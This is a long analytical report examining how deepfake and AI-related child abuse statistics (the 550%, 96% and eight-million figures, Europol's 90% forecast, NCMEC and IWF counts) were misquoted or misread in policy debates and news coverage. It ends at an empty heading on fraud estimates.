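The regulator repeated "550% year on year" the next day on its blog, in *Addressing deepfake image-based abuse*. The Nightly's *Survivors and advocates plea for Labor's deepfake pornography laws to go further* reported it from the hearing, and the news agency AAP did so again in *Urgent call to pass deepfake sexual image sharing laws*, when the committee published its findings. The committee had quoted the sentence, with emphasis added, in the chapter of its report called *Key Issues*. Just before it, the committee quoted a claim that deepfakes were doubling every six months, which gives a very different total:

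| Claim | Growth per year | Videos in 2023, starting from 14,678 in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Up 550% over four years | 1.6 times | about 95,000 |
| Doubling every six months | 4 times | about 3.8 million |
| Up 550% every year | 6.5 times | about 26 million |

The committee did not comment on the difference. Its footnotes for these claims cite other people's evidence, such as a professor's submission and the hearing transcript, rather than the surveys. The committee already had the correct version in eSafety's written submission, which it cites several times in the same chapter.

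### A fact check in Northern Ireland

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly quoted the same surveys on 26 January 2026, in a debate about online safety and violence against women and girls. Connie Egan of the Alliance Party correctly described the 550% figure as an increase from 2019 to 2023. Diane Forsythe of the Democratic Unionist Party said that Security Hero had assessed "all deepfake videos online". Gerry Carroll of People Before Profit said, in the present tense, that 96% of deepfakes are nonconsensual pornography, and gave no date for the figure.

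FactCheckNI asked all three where their figures came from. Egan pointed to the 2023 report. Carroll's office had used a press release from a campaign group, the End Violence Against Women Coalition. The release cited Deeptrace's survey under the company's later name, Sensity. Forsythe had not replied before publication. FactCheckNI concluded that the statistics were "supported by evidence", relying on the same two reports.

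The fact-checkers described how the companies had searched and noted that neither report was strictly academic, but they didn't ask whether such searches could support a claim about all deepfakes. Their main caveat was that the technology is changing quickly. They treated the difference between 14,678 and 95,820 as growth, although some of it could reflect a wider search. They also mentioned that the *International AI Safety Report* had highlighted similar results, but acknowledged that its first edition cited the same 2019 study as Carroll, so this was not independent confirmation.

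Comparing a quotation with its source is still worthwhile. It would have exposed the Australian mistake in minutes, since Security Hero described its 550% as an increase since 2019. This check can catch what Joel Best calls a mutant statistic, one that was distorted as people repeated it, but not a statistic that was flawed from the start.

### What the laws cover and the survey did not

Deeptrace counted openly labelled videos on public websites, mostly of famous women. Both the American bill and the Australian law cover much more:

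| Material or act | Counted in 2019 | DEFIANCE Act, as the Senate passed it | Australia's 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled deepfake videos on public sites | Yes | Yes, if they look real | Yes |
| Still images | Almost none | Yes, if they look real | Yes |
| Fakes sent in private messages | No | Yes, if they look real | Yes |
| Fakes that the maker never shares | No | In some cases | No |
| Threats to share a fake | No | If the person made or holds it and intends to share it | No |
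| Real intimate images shared without consent | No | Yes | Yes |

The DEFIANCE Act applies only to fakes that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real picture, but labelling a fake as fake is no defence. Deeptrace counted videos labelled as deepfakes, however crude, so some of its 14,678 videos might fall outside the bill. If the maker never meant to share a fake, the victim must show that the maker knew about, or recklessly ignored, both the lack of consent and the harm or likely harm.

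*New criminal laws to combat sexually explicit deepfakes* (Dreyfus, 2024) gives the maximum sentences under the Australian law as six years in prison for sharing sexual material without consent, and seven if the sharer also made or altered it. The Attorney-General's Department explained that the offences apply equally to real and altered material. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, told colleagues that the offences cover only pictures of adults because other legislation deals with children.

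The bill closed a legal gap. Federal prosecutors told the Senate committee that the existing offence applied only to "private sexual material", meaning material for which a reasonable person would expect privacy. Someone who put a victim's face on a publicly available pornographic video would generally not have committed that offence, because the victim had no expectation of privacy in an ordinary picture of a face. This argument did not depend on what share of deepfakes were sexual videos.

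Australia also had an existing civil law against posting the kind of celebrity deepfake that dominated the 2019 survey. Under the Online Safety Act, the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay $343,500 for posting deepfakes of several high-profile Australian women on MrDeepFakes (eSafety, *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*).

### What difference the figures made

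The timing makes it unlikely that the year-on-year error produced the Australian law. The government had promised the bill after a meeting of national and state leaders in May 2024, and the Attorney-General presented it to parliament on 5 June, in the speech *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024* (Dreyfus, 2024). Inman Grant gave her evidence almost seven weeks later. The committee's conclusions used no percentages and relied on the harm to victims, the value of deterrence and the weaknesses of the existing offence. The committee urged senators to pass the bill "urgently", and parliament passed it on 21 August. A belief in explosive growth may have contributed to the committee's urgency, but nothing in its report shows that it did.

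Growth rates matter more when a government decides how many investigators to hire. An agency that receives 100 complaints about deepfakes this year would receive about 650 in four years if complaints grew by 60% a year, but almost 180,000 if they grew by 550% a year. No agency would hire for 180,000 complaints without checking the figure, but even a much smaller overestimate could waste money or make a sensible budget look far too small.

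eSafety's submission contained better evidence for that kind of decision. In a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography since they turned 18, and in Australia the figure was 3.7%. Among the Australians, 2.6% said that somebody had made such material of them and 1.9% that somebody had posted or sent it. People can't report fakes they have never discovered, and some may be mistaken about how a picture was made. But these percentages describe the share of a known population who say they have been harmed, whereas 96% describes the contents of a collection of videos. The committee's discussion of harm quotes the 550% but none of these results.

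Complaints to the regulator, eSafety, suggest another way the well-known figures could mislead. It received 7,267 reports in 2023–24 of image-based abuse, its term for making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without consent. About 55% of the reports up to the end of March concerned threats to share, and 68% came from boys and men, the main targets of sexual extortion. The reports include real pictures, so they don't contradict the finding that deepfake pornography overwhelmingly shows women. But the new offences left out threats, the conduct that people most often reported. eSafety had pointed out this gap, and the committee responded by recommending that the federal and state governments develop consistent offences for making threats and for creating sexual material without consent.

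A more serious concern is that the 96% figure draws attention to celebrity videos and away from still images, "nudify" apps and schoolchildren. In their summary, Durbin and Graham emphasised the harassment of "public figures, politicians, and celebrities". Their example was the fake pictures of Taylor Swift from January 2024. Deeptrace's method would mostly have missed these because they were still images. Australia's 2024 law didn't ban the tools, and Anika Wells, the Minister for Communications and Sport, later acknowledged that no federal offence or restriction covered the use or distribution of nudify services.

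But many of the people who quoted the figures also talked about the apps. Inman Grant spent one paragraph on the statistics and much of her statement on nudify apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material. Ocasio-Cortez said in her YouTube video that her real concern was the targeting of "everyday people", and the findings in the DEFIANCE Act describe software that removes the clothes from a photograph. eSafety has since taken action against services that people used to nudify Australian schoolchildren. The argument that the 96% figure distracted lawmakers is therefore plausible but weak, at least for Australia and the United States.

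When Wells announced plans to restrict the apps, she too said that an estimated 99% of sexual deepfakes show women and girls. But most of her evidence was about children. She said that reports to eSafety of digitally altered intimate images of under-18s had doubled in 18 months, that four in five of these reports concerned girls, and that investigators had found 50 victims at one Melbourne high school. These figures describe the people she wanted to protect far better than a survey of celebrity videos, but they can mislead too. eSafety was urging schools to report more deepfakes, so the number of reports could rise even if the abuse did not.

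## Projections later quoted as counts: eight million deepfakes and 90% synthetic content

In February 2026 the British government said that people had shared around eight million deepfakes in 2025. The number was a forecast from a year earlier, and the government cited no count confirming it. *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency, includes another forecast, that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. That year has arrived, but the best measurement covers only one kind of content.

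### From "will be shared" to "were shared"

The eight million figure appeared in *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, a UK government case study about a unit that connects police and government departments with technology companies. Officials wrote that a "projected eight million will be shared" in 2025, up from half a million in 2023, and named no source. The page is undated, but a supplier linked to it on 6 February 2025, in Billsborough (2025), *Working to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, and Biometric Update covered it that month in *UK government declares deepfakes greatest challenge of the online age*. The supplier's link appeared only about five weeks into 2025, so the figure can't have been a measurement.

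On 5 February 2026, the UK government wrote in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* that 8,000,000 deepfakes "are estimated to have been shared" in 2025. Two weeks later, it wrote in *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* that around eight million "were shared". It gave no source or method either time. If someone had counted the deepfakes in the meantime, the result would probably have differed at least a little from the forecast.

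The figure for 2023 almost certainly comes from DeepMedia, a company that develops detection tools. In the earliest known news report of it, the Reuters story *Deepfaking it* (30 May 2023), Ulmer and Tong reported DeepMedia's estimate that people would share about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media worldwide in 2023. So the starting point was also a forecast. It too was later quoted as a count, when *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), which presents a set of real-world deepfakes for testing detectors, stated that the 500,000 "were shared".

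DeepMedia's estimate covered video and voice deepfakes on social media worldwide. The British government's announcement of 5 February 2026 also includes still images in its definition of deepfakes, and neither of the 2026 pages specifies where people shared them. The later page gives the number straight after describing deepfakes as a threat to the UK, so a reader could easily mistake a global forecast for a British total.

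### Four doublings

Doubling every six months means four doublings in two years, and

500,000 × 2⁴ = 8,000,000

The exact match suggests that somebody extended DeepMedia's figure with a rule of thumb. *The Emerging Threat Landscape*, a paper promoting a detection product called Proofly, gives DeepMedia's 500,000 for 2023, projects eight million for 2025, and describes this as consistent with doubling every six months. But the paper is undated, and its writers may have found the eight million on the government's website and worked out the doubling afterwards. The government certainly published a forecast, and that forecast very likely started from DeepMedia's number, but it is unknown who did the multiplication.

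The doubling rule probably goes back to Deeptrace, the company behind the 2019 survey. The Hindu reported that Deeptrace had found 49,081 deepfake videos by June 2020, twice as many as in January. The company, renamed Sensity, counted 85,047 in December 2020 and wrote that the number had been "roughly doubling every six months" since 2018. A University of Kent newsletter (2022) lists this total alongside the company's first count, 7,964 in December 2018. The total therefore grew 10.7 times in two years, doubling about every seven months. Over two years, this slightly slower rate reduces the projection from eight million to 5.3 million.

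Sensity's figure was also a running total, while DeepMedia estimated how many deepfakes people would share in one year. A running total can double without any increase in activity. If people post 10,000 videos every six months, the total doubles to 20,000 in the second period and reaches 30,000 in the third. The two measures grow at the same rate only while growth stays exponential. The search may also have widened, since Deeptrace covered 23 sites in 2019 and Sensity later advertised a system that could monitor more than 500 sources.

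Later counts don't fit the six-month doubling rule well. At that rate, the 85,047 videos counted in December 2020 would have grown to about 3.8 million by September 2023. The researcher whose analysis WIRED published counted 244,625 on 35 leading sites for deepfake pornography. That count didn't cover the whole internet, but the rule would be right only if those sites held about 6% of all deepfake videos. The total on the 35 sites took about ten months to double in 2022 and 2023. This is better evidence of growth than the Sensity series because the list of sites stayed the same, though it covers only pornography and may leave out older videos that have disappeared.

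DeepMedia also gave Reuters growth rates. It had found three times as many video deepfakes and eight times as many voice deepfakes as in the same part of 2022. Applying each of these rates to the same starting point gives very different forecasts:

| Growth assumption | Growth over two years | Deepfakes shared in 2025, starting from 500,000 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every ten months, as on the 35 sites | 5.3 times | 2.6 million |
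| Tripling every year, DeepMedia's rate for video | 9 times | 4.5 million |
| Deeptrace's and Sensity's counts, 2018 to 2020 | 10.7 times | 5.3 million |
| Doubling every six months | 16 times | 8 million |
| Eightfold every year, DeepMedia's rate for voice | 64 times | 32 million |

Eight million is therefore a reasonable guess from the middle of a wide range. An honest forecast would have included the range.

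The eight million figure could also be far too low, especially if still images count. The "nudify" websites that ISD identified in 2026 had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. If one in 50 of each month's visitors made a single picture, these sites alone would produce 9.6 million fakes a year, although users might never share many of them. In *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes*, Ben Colman, who runs the detection company Reality Defender, said the government's number was small compared with what his company observed. Reality Defender has a commercial interest in large numbers. Sentinel, an Estonian competitor, put the number of deepfakes online at more than 100 million, according to Invest in Estonia's *Estonian company Sentinel fighting the war of AI*. Companies' totals differ by a factor of 200, probably because they are counting different things.

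### Growth of 300%, 900% or 1,500% a year

An increase from 500,000 to eight million in two years is a fourfold increase each year, or 300% annually. Other writers have given much higher annual rates for the same increase. The computer scientist Siwei Lyu described it as "annual growth nearing 900%" (Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*). At 900% a year, 500,000 would have become 50 million. Miyachi (2026), in *Deepfakes Year in Review*, gave an annual rate of nearly 1,500%, which is the increase over the whole two years. Compounded, that rate would give 128 million. Identity Week's *ACE leads the Deepfake Detection Challenge creating two million assets* instead understates the growth, describing eight million as "an increase of 500,000 from 2023", which would mean there were already 7.5 million in 2023.

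The 900% growth rate is older than either of the numbers it now accompanies. *How to tell reality from a deepfake?* (Letzing, 2021), a World Economic Forum article, gave an annual rate of about 900% and cited a startup's estimate that deepfake videos had increased from 14,678 in 2019 to 145,277 by June 2020. The startup was probably Sentinel, which claimed a 900% rise since 2019. But 14,678 is Deeptrace's count, so the calculation seems to compare one company's search with another's. Deeptrace's own count for June 2020 was 49,081, a third of the startup's estimate and an increase of 234%. Much of the 900% may therefore reflect differences between the two searches. *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (Colman, 2025) still cited the 900% rate in the present tense in July 2025.

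The eight million figure has also been credited to different sources. Lyu and Miyachi both attribute it to DeepStrike, a cybersecurity company. Bright Defense's *Deepfake Statistics* credits DeepMedia via Reuters, but the Reuters story contains only the 500,000 figure. Khalil (2025), *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, which DeepStrike updated in November 2026, explains that the company had repeated a British government estimate. The government web page gives no source for that estimate. DeepStrike's article also corrects the growth rate to about fourfold a year and warns that no authoritative system counts every deepfake.

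### The figure in European and British policy

The European Parliament used the forecast in its July 2025 briefing *Children and deepfakes*. The summary keeps the word "projected". It also calls for tools and methods to tackle the threats "at the required scale and pace". The same phrase appears in the British case study, which is probably where the number came from.

In its next sentence, the briefing quotes the European Commission's statement that pornography makes up about 98% of deepfakes. Anyone who combines this with the eight million figure will conclude that people shared 7.8 million pornographic deepfakes in 2025. But 98% matches Security Hero's figure, which described a collection of videos, while the figure DeepMedia started from included voice recordings, few of which are likely to be pornographic. The briefing gives better reasons for protecting children, such as their difficulty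 in recognising deepfakes. Its summary also points out that the EU has no indicators for monitoring what children do online, which is a more useful point about the evidence than either number.

In Britain, the government cited the figure of eight million deepfakes when it introduced a plan to test detectors against realistic cases of sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation. The plan would make sense even if the true number were two million or 30 million, because police and platforms need to know whether their tools work. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* provided stronger evidence of that need. When open-source detectors were tested on its material, a standard score for telling fakes from genuine media fell by about 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, compared with the detectors' original tests.

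The eight million figure would matter more to someone deciding how much material a detection system must process, or to a minister who later wanted to show that a policy had worked. If a proper count for 2026 found five million deepfakes, the government could announce a fall of more than a third, even though the eight million was a projection and not a count.

### Europol's 90%

A 2022 Europol report said experts estimated that "as much as 90 %" of online content might be synthetically generated by 2026. The footnote cites only Nina Schick's book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse* (2020), without a page number, so readers can't tell from the report which experts made the estimate or how. The book came out two years before ChatGPT, so the forecast predates most of the tools that now produce synthetic text and pictures.

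The wording makes the forecast almost impossible to disprove. "As much as" sets an upper limit and "may" allows anything below it, so a result of 5% would be consistent with the sentence. People who remember only "90% by 2026" mistake the upper limit for the expected figure.

The 90% projection covers all synthetic media, not just misuse. Europol defined synthetic media as media that AI has generated or manipulated, and said most of it is made for games or to improve services or quality of life. Read literally, that definition includes a photograph that a phone has sharpened with AI. But the projection appears in a police report, in a passage about disinformation, so readers could easily mistake it for a forecast of deception.

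The closest thing to a check comes from Graphite, a marketing company that helps businesses appear in search results. In 2025 Graphite used detection software to look for AI-written text in 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The software classed about half of the newest articles, which dated from the first half of 2025, as AI-written. The share had risen steeply after ChatGPT's release and then levelled off during 2024, so a forecast that extended the early curve would have been too high. The result depends on the detector's accuracy and on how much AI text an article must contain to count as AI-written.

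Half is well short of 90%, but Graphite measured new articles, and Europol's sentence covers all online content, including videos, photographs, music and social media posts. Let w be the share of new content that consists of articles. If half of the articles are synthetic, the synthetic share of everything else would have to be

(0.9 − 0.5w) / (1 − w)

for the total to reach 90%. If articles make up 10% of new content, 94% of the rest would have to be synthetic. If they make up more than 20%, the total can't reach 90% at all. Articles are probably a much smaller part of what people put online, at least when every post and photograph counts as one item, so Graphite's result can't settle the question. It does show that 90% was far too high for articles.

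AI's share of new content is also different from its share of everything online. Suppose a website has published the same number of articles every year for ten years, and AI wrote half of those from the last two years and none before. AI would then have written only 10% of all the site's articles. For 90% of everything online to be synthetic, the web would have to contain nine times as much synthetic content as human-made content still online.

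The answer changes again if one counts what people see. In another study, Graphite found that people had written about 86% of the articles in Google's search results. AI-written articles were common on the web but much less common in those results. For deception, the share in search results matters more than the share on the web, but Europol's sentence could refer to either.

### How to label and check a projection

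Anyone who quotes a projection should state its starting point, growth assumption and scope. The British government could have written: "If deepfakes keep doubling every six months, people will share about eight million video and voice deepfakes on social media worldwide in 2025. This estimate starts from a company's forecast of 500,000 for 2023. At slower rates seen in the past, the total would be between three and five million." This wording is longer, but it would have made it much harder for later writers to mistake the number for a count or a British total.

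A projection can be partly checked before the date it covers. Doubling every six months implies two million deepfakes in 2024, and that year was already over when the government published its forecast. Officials could have tested both the starting point and the growth rate by asking DeepMedia for its final count for 2023 and a comparable one for 2024. If the company had no such counts, they would have learned that the forecast had no firm basis.

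When the forecast date arrives, somebody has to repeat the original measurement with the same definition and the same search. A fixed list of sites or a random sample of posts can show whether the number is doubling every six months or every ten months, even if it can't give a global total. The forecaster should also specify in advance what result would count as a miss. For Europol's claim, that could have been a synthetic share below 70% in a random sample of articles, videos and images posted in 2026, with a stated rule for how much AI editing makes an item synthetic.

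If nobody has measured the number, it should still be described as a projection. An accurate sentence in February 2026 would have been "In early 2025 the government projected that people would share eight million deepfakes that year, and no count is available."

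## Reports of AI-related child sexual abuse material in the United States

In July 2025 the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) told the *New York Times* that it had received 485,000 reports linked to generative AI in six months. This number came from a count, unlike the figure of eight million deepfakes, but many people, including two senators, took it as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the reports. It said that almost all of them concerned files in data it had collected to train AI models, and that none involved AI-generated material.

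NCMEC is a nonprofit organisation that Congress established to receive tips about child sexual exploitation and share them with the police. It does this through the CyberTipline. US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) there if they become aware of it. NCMEC has tracked reports linked to generative AI since January 2023. The yearly totals below come from NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, and the half-year total is the one in the *Times*:

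| Period | CyberTipline reports linked to generative AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 485,000 |
| All of 2025 | 1.5 million |

Part of the first big increase came from changes in reporting. NCMEC's *Briefly*, a guide for policymakers, explains that more AI companies had started to report, and that companies were reporting more kinds of conduct. Cases had therefore become more likely to be recorded, whether or not there were more of them. Coffren (2025), testifying for NCMEC before a Senate committee that December, included the 1,325% rise from 2023 to 2024 in a list of "dramatic increases".

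### One checkbox with several meanings

The CyberTipline's reporting form has a single checkbox for generative AI, which NCMEC added in October 2023. According to the technical documentation, it marks a file that the company believes AI generated. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford University researcher who had interviewed staff at NCMEC and several companies about the form, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies used the checkbox much more loosely. A tick could mean that a user had made a new abuse image with AI, had only typed a request for one, or had uploaded an existing one to an AI tool. It could also mean that the company had found a known abuse image in its training data. Companies could explain which they meant in a free-text box, but they didn't have to.

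Companies also failed to flag some AI-generated images in their reports. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a study in which Pfefferkorn's team interviewed 52 people and found that mainstream platforms reported the abuse material they discovered without systematically checking whether it was AI-generated. NCMEC and the police had to do this instead. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had flagged only about 11,000. The total number of AI-related reports could therefore overstate how much AI-generated material companies had found, even though companies failed to identify much of the AI-generated material they sent.

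### The "flood" of July 2025

The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the *Times* story under nearly the same headline, *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the internet* (2025). The reprint seems to preserve the original wording: NCMEC had received "485,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM, including stills and videos". Amazon had sent 380,000 of these, OpenAI 75,000, and everyone else about 30,000. John Shehan, a senior NCMEC official, cautioned in the story that the companies filing the most reports were typically the ones that searched most actively.

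The next day the *Times* added a correction explaining that the total included attempts to create material as well as AI-generated material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes the correction, which was still wrong about most of the reports because Amazon's involved neither. Other outlets had already repeated the original description, including Engadget in *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet*.

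NCMEC published its own half-year figures on 4 September in *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025). It described them more carefully, as reports of generative AI "related to child sexual exploitation", but didn't break them down. The new total was 440,419, up from 6,835 in the first half of 2024. NCMEC didn't explain why the total was lower than July's 485,000. The two sets of figures are inconsistent, because Amazon's and OpenAI's reports alone came to 455,000 in the July figures, more than the entire new total.

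By then, two senators had used the July figure to argue for a bill. John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act on 22 July. Senator Cornyn's press release, *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), claimed that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate" and cited nearly half a million "incidents of AI-related CSAM" in six months.

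The bill would have a government agency write voluntary guidelines for finding known CSAM in training data, and would limit the liability of companies that followed them. Amazon was already screening its training data for such material. Its reports suggested that a lot of abuse material was getting into training data, which made them better evidence for the bill than the sponsors realised. If the bill became law and worked, more companies would screen their data and the number of AI-related reports would rise. Anyone who still mistook the total for a count of AI-generated images would then conclude that the law had failed. LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) shows no progress since the Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee.

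### What Amazon had found

Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) gave the explanation six months later, on 29 January 2026. According to a full reprint, The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon had scanned AI training data from outside sources, including the public web. Its software flagged files that matched a database of known abuse images of real victims, and Amazon removed them before training its models.

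The comparison relied on hashes, short codes computed from files and used to identify copies of them. Some systems also match similar files, so that they can recognise cropped or resized copies. A looser threshold for a match catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Amazon said that it had deliberately chosen an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced "a high percentage of false positives", but it didn't give the percentage.

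Amazon's 380,000 reports made up 78% of the half-year total. Plausibly, none of them involved AI-generated material, since the database contained images of real victims, though a loose matching threshold might have caught a few known images that somebody had altered with AI. NCMEC couldn't check because Amazon had sent neither the files nor their hashes.

The misreading hid a different problem. Amazon told NCMEC almost nothing about where it had found the reported images, so NCMEC couldn't trace them or ask websites to take them down. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that nothing could be done with the reports. Amazon sent 1.1 million of them in all of 2025. If only one in ten was a correct match, more than 100,000 reports concerned real abuse images in circulation, probably on the public web.

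### What Amazon and NCMEC could have clarified sooner

Pfefferkorn published her letter to NCMEC on the day of the Bloomberg story. She argued that NCMEC designs the form and had known for at least a year that companies used the checkbox in different ways. NCMEC could have mentioned this when it gave the *Times* its figures in July, or in its own article in September.

NCMEC replied within a day. It had recently started making its reporting systems more detailed, a project it expected to take several years. But it pointed out that companies largely decide what to put in their reports, and that Amazon had chosen to include very little. It also said it had learned about the false positives only the week before.

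Amazon could have prevented the misunderstanding with a short statement like the one Pfefferkorn drafted for it. Her draft explained that the reports came from scanning training data, that the cautious threshold had probably produced many false positives, and that to Amazon's knowledge none of the material was AI-generated. Amazon presumably knew all this from the start, but when the *Times* asked for comment, it only pointed to reports it had already published online.

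Pfefferkorn also wondered whether NCMEC had ever asked Amazon to explain its reports. Amazon AI Services, the unit that filed them, had gone from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000. Amazon later gave a partial answer in a statement printed in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. It said it had told NCMEC when it set up the reporting channel in 2024 that the reports wouldn't be actionable, because the scanned data came from third parties. If so, NCMEC knew enough by July 2025 to warn journalists that Amazon's reports were unusual, even if it didn't yet know about the false positives.

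The confusion also unfairly made Amazon's AI products seem to produce five times as much abuse material as OpenAI's. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had sent fewer than 30 reports. This low count doesn't show that people rarely misused its models, because Stable Diffusion is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it without the company seeing what they make. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how offenders adapt open models on their own computers, using existing abuse images. Companies can report this material only if it later appears on a service they can scan.

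Techdirt argues that the mistaken figure led to new bills and spending, but the only bill it mentions is the one about training data. States had already enacted more than three dozen laws against AI-generated CSAM when the *Times* story appeared, so the figure can't have caused those.

The correction also didn't reach everyone. In a July 2026 paper, Kale and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn still cited more than 440,000 "reports of AI-generated material" in the first half of 2025, and compared this with 7,000 reports "in 2023-2024". But 7,000 was roughly the total for the first half of 2024 alone, and the two-year total was about 72,000.

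### NCMEC's breakdown for 2025

NCMEC explained its 2025 total on 31 March 2026, in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). It set aside Amazon's reports, sorted others into five categories, and listed separately those it couldn't classify:

| What the report was about | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services' reports, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
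| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing a prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users altering or manipulating a CSAM file with AI, with no text prompt in the report | more than 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming through chat | about 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how anyone used it | more than 133,000 |

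The categories for generating or possessing, attempting to generate, and altering add up to 182,000 reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes these as reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. About four-fifths of them come from the category without text prompts. Those reports are serious because they concern people putting abuse images into an AI tool, but they don't necessarily show that the tool produced a new image. Only the category of 7,000 reports specifically covers people who had made or possessed AI-generated material. This distinction was lost again in August 2026, when a Google executive described the 182,000 as reports "involving AI-generated content" (Brooks, 2026, *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*).

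Some people also overstated the correction. McNulty told Bloomberg that, apart from Amazon's, the AI-related reports had come in "really, really small volumes". Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. But excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC still received about 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, six times the total for 2024. Based on the July figures, there were about 105,000 in the first half of 2025, compared with 6,835 in the first half of 2024. McNulty may have been referring only to reports about training data. Other companies sent about 12,000 of those, a small number only in comparison with Amazon's.

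Nobody knows how much of this growth reflects more abuse. OpenAI sent 75,000 of the 105,000 reports, so the total depends heavily on one company's reporting. Changes in the law can also greatly increase the number of reports. Online platforms sent the CyberTipline 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the increase to a 2024 law that made such reports compulsory.

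In a later version of its web page on generative AI, NCMEC gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000" and no longer mentions Amazon. It also puts the number of unclear reports at more than 200,000, about half the new total. Removing Amazon's reports makes the figure much more useful, but may have made the yearly series inconsistent. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and NCMEC hasn't said whether its total of 67,000 for that year includes them. If it does, the 2024 total without Amazon was about 36,000, and the increase to 2025 was elevenfold, not sixfold as the page implies.

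### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit, avoids many of these problems because its analysts assess each image or video to decide whether it is criminal under UK law and whether it appears to be AI-generated. Its total therefore excludes text prompts and unchecked software matches.

In 2025, IWF analysts found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to the IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026). The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* shows that 4,586 of these were images, about 1% of all the criminal images the IWF recorded that year. The other 3,443 were videos, about 5% of all criminal videos. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* puts 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

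The IWF found only 13 AI-generated videos in 2024, so the number rose more than 260-fold in a year. But the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for both years. If the IWF used the same definition throughout, it found about 7,000 items in 2024, which means the overall increase was only about 15% and the number of AI-generated images fell by about a third. Offenders may have switched to video because video tools became much better, but the IWF might also have come across an unusually large collection of images in 2024.

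An older IWF figure was also still circulating in May 2026, when *AI-generated child abuse material surges in Europe, data shows* (Trindade Pereira) reported that the number of webpages with such material rose 400% in the first half of 2025, to 210. That implies 42 webpages a year earlier, few enough for a handful of new sites to change the percentage considerably. The count also doesn't measure the number of images, since a webpage may hold one or hundreds.

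The IWF's totals are best treated as minimums. Its analysts can assess only what they find or what others report, so they miss most of what offenders keep on their own computers or send privately. The most realistic fakes are also the hardest to recognise as AI-generated. The totals include only images that are criminal under UK law, which leaves out many AI-generated images. In 2023, for example, the IWF found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark web forum and judged about 3,000 of them to be criminal.

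Neither organisation's count can show how many children have been harmed. NCMEC knows of more than 275 victims of AI-generated CSAM whom investigators identified in 2024 and 2025, but it will never have heard of many others. Surveys such as UNICEF's can reach some of them by asking children directly. In a Thorn survey that Kale and colleagues cite, one in 17 American teenagers said that somebody had targeted them with deepfake nudes.

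### Changes to the form and to companies' reports

The checkbox had apparently not changed by March 2026. Boostport's *cybertipline* (2026), a software package generated from NCMEC's technical specification, still had a single yes-or-no field for generative AI on each file. Companies could label a whole report as concerning sextortion or spam, but they had no label for the role of AI.

A more detailed checkbox might not have prevented the confusion over Amazon's reports. The checkbox applies to individual files, and Amazon didn't include the files, so it is unclear how Amazon could have ticked it. NCMEC counted only about 11,000 files that companies had flagged as AI-generated over three years, far fewer than the number of Amazon's reports. NCMEC may have classed those reports as AI-related for another reason, such as the name Amazon AI Services. The form therefore needs a question about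 how AI was involved in the case as a whole, and NCMEC's five categories could be the answer options.

Companies changed their practices faster than NCMEC changed the form. By early 2026, NCMEC had seen "significant reporting improvements" from Amazon AI Services and two other companies, which let it refer more cases to the police or ask websites to remove material.

Google has started to tag likely AI-generated files automatically. In 30 days its software tagged about 50,000 files, or 6% of those it analysed, according to Brooks, who doesn't give an error rate. That is more than four times as many as all companies together had flagged in the previous three years. At the same pace, Google alone would tag about 600,000 files a year. The tags should help investigators identify images of children who may be in danger now. But the number of files that companies flag as AI-generated will probably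 rise steeply in 2026, even if offenders make no more of them than in 2025.

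## Estimates of deepfake and voice-cloning fraud

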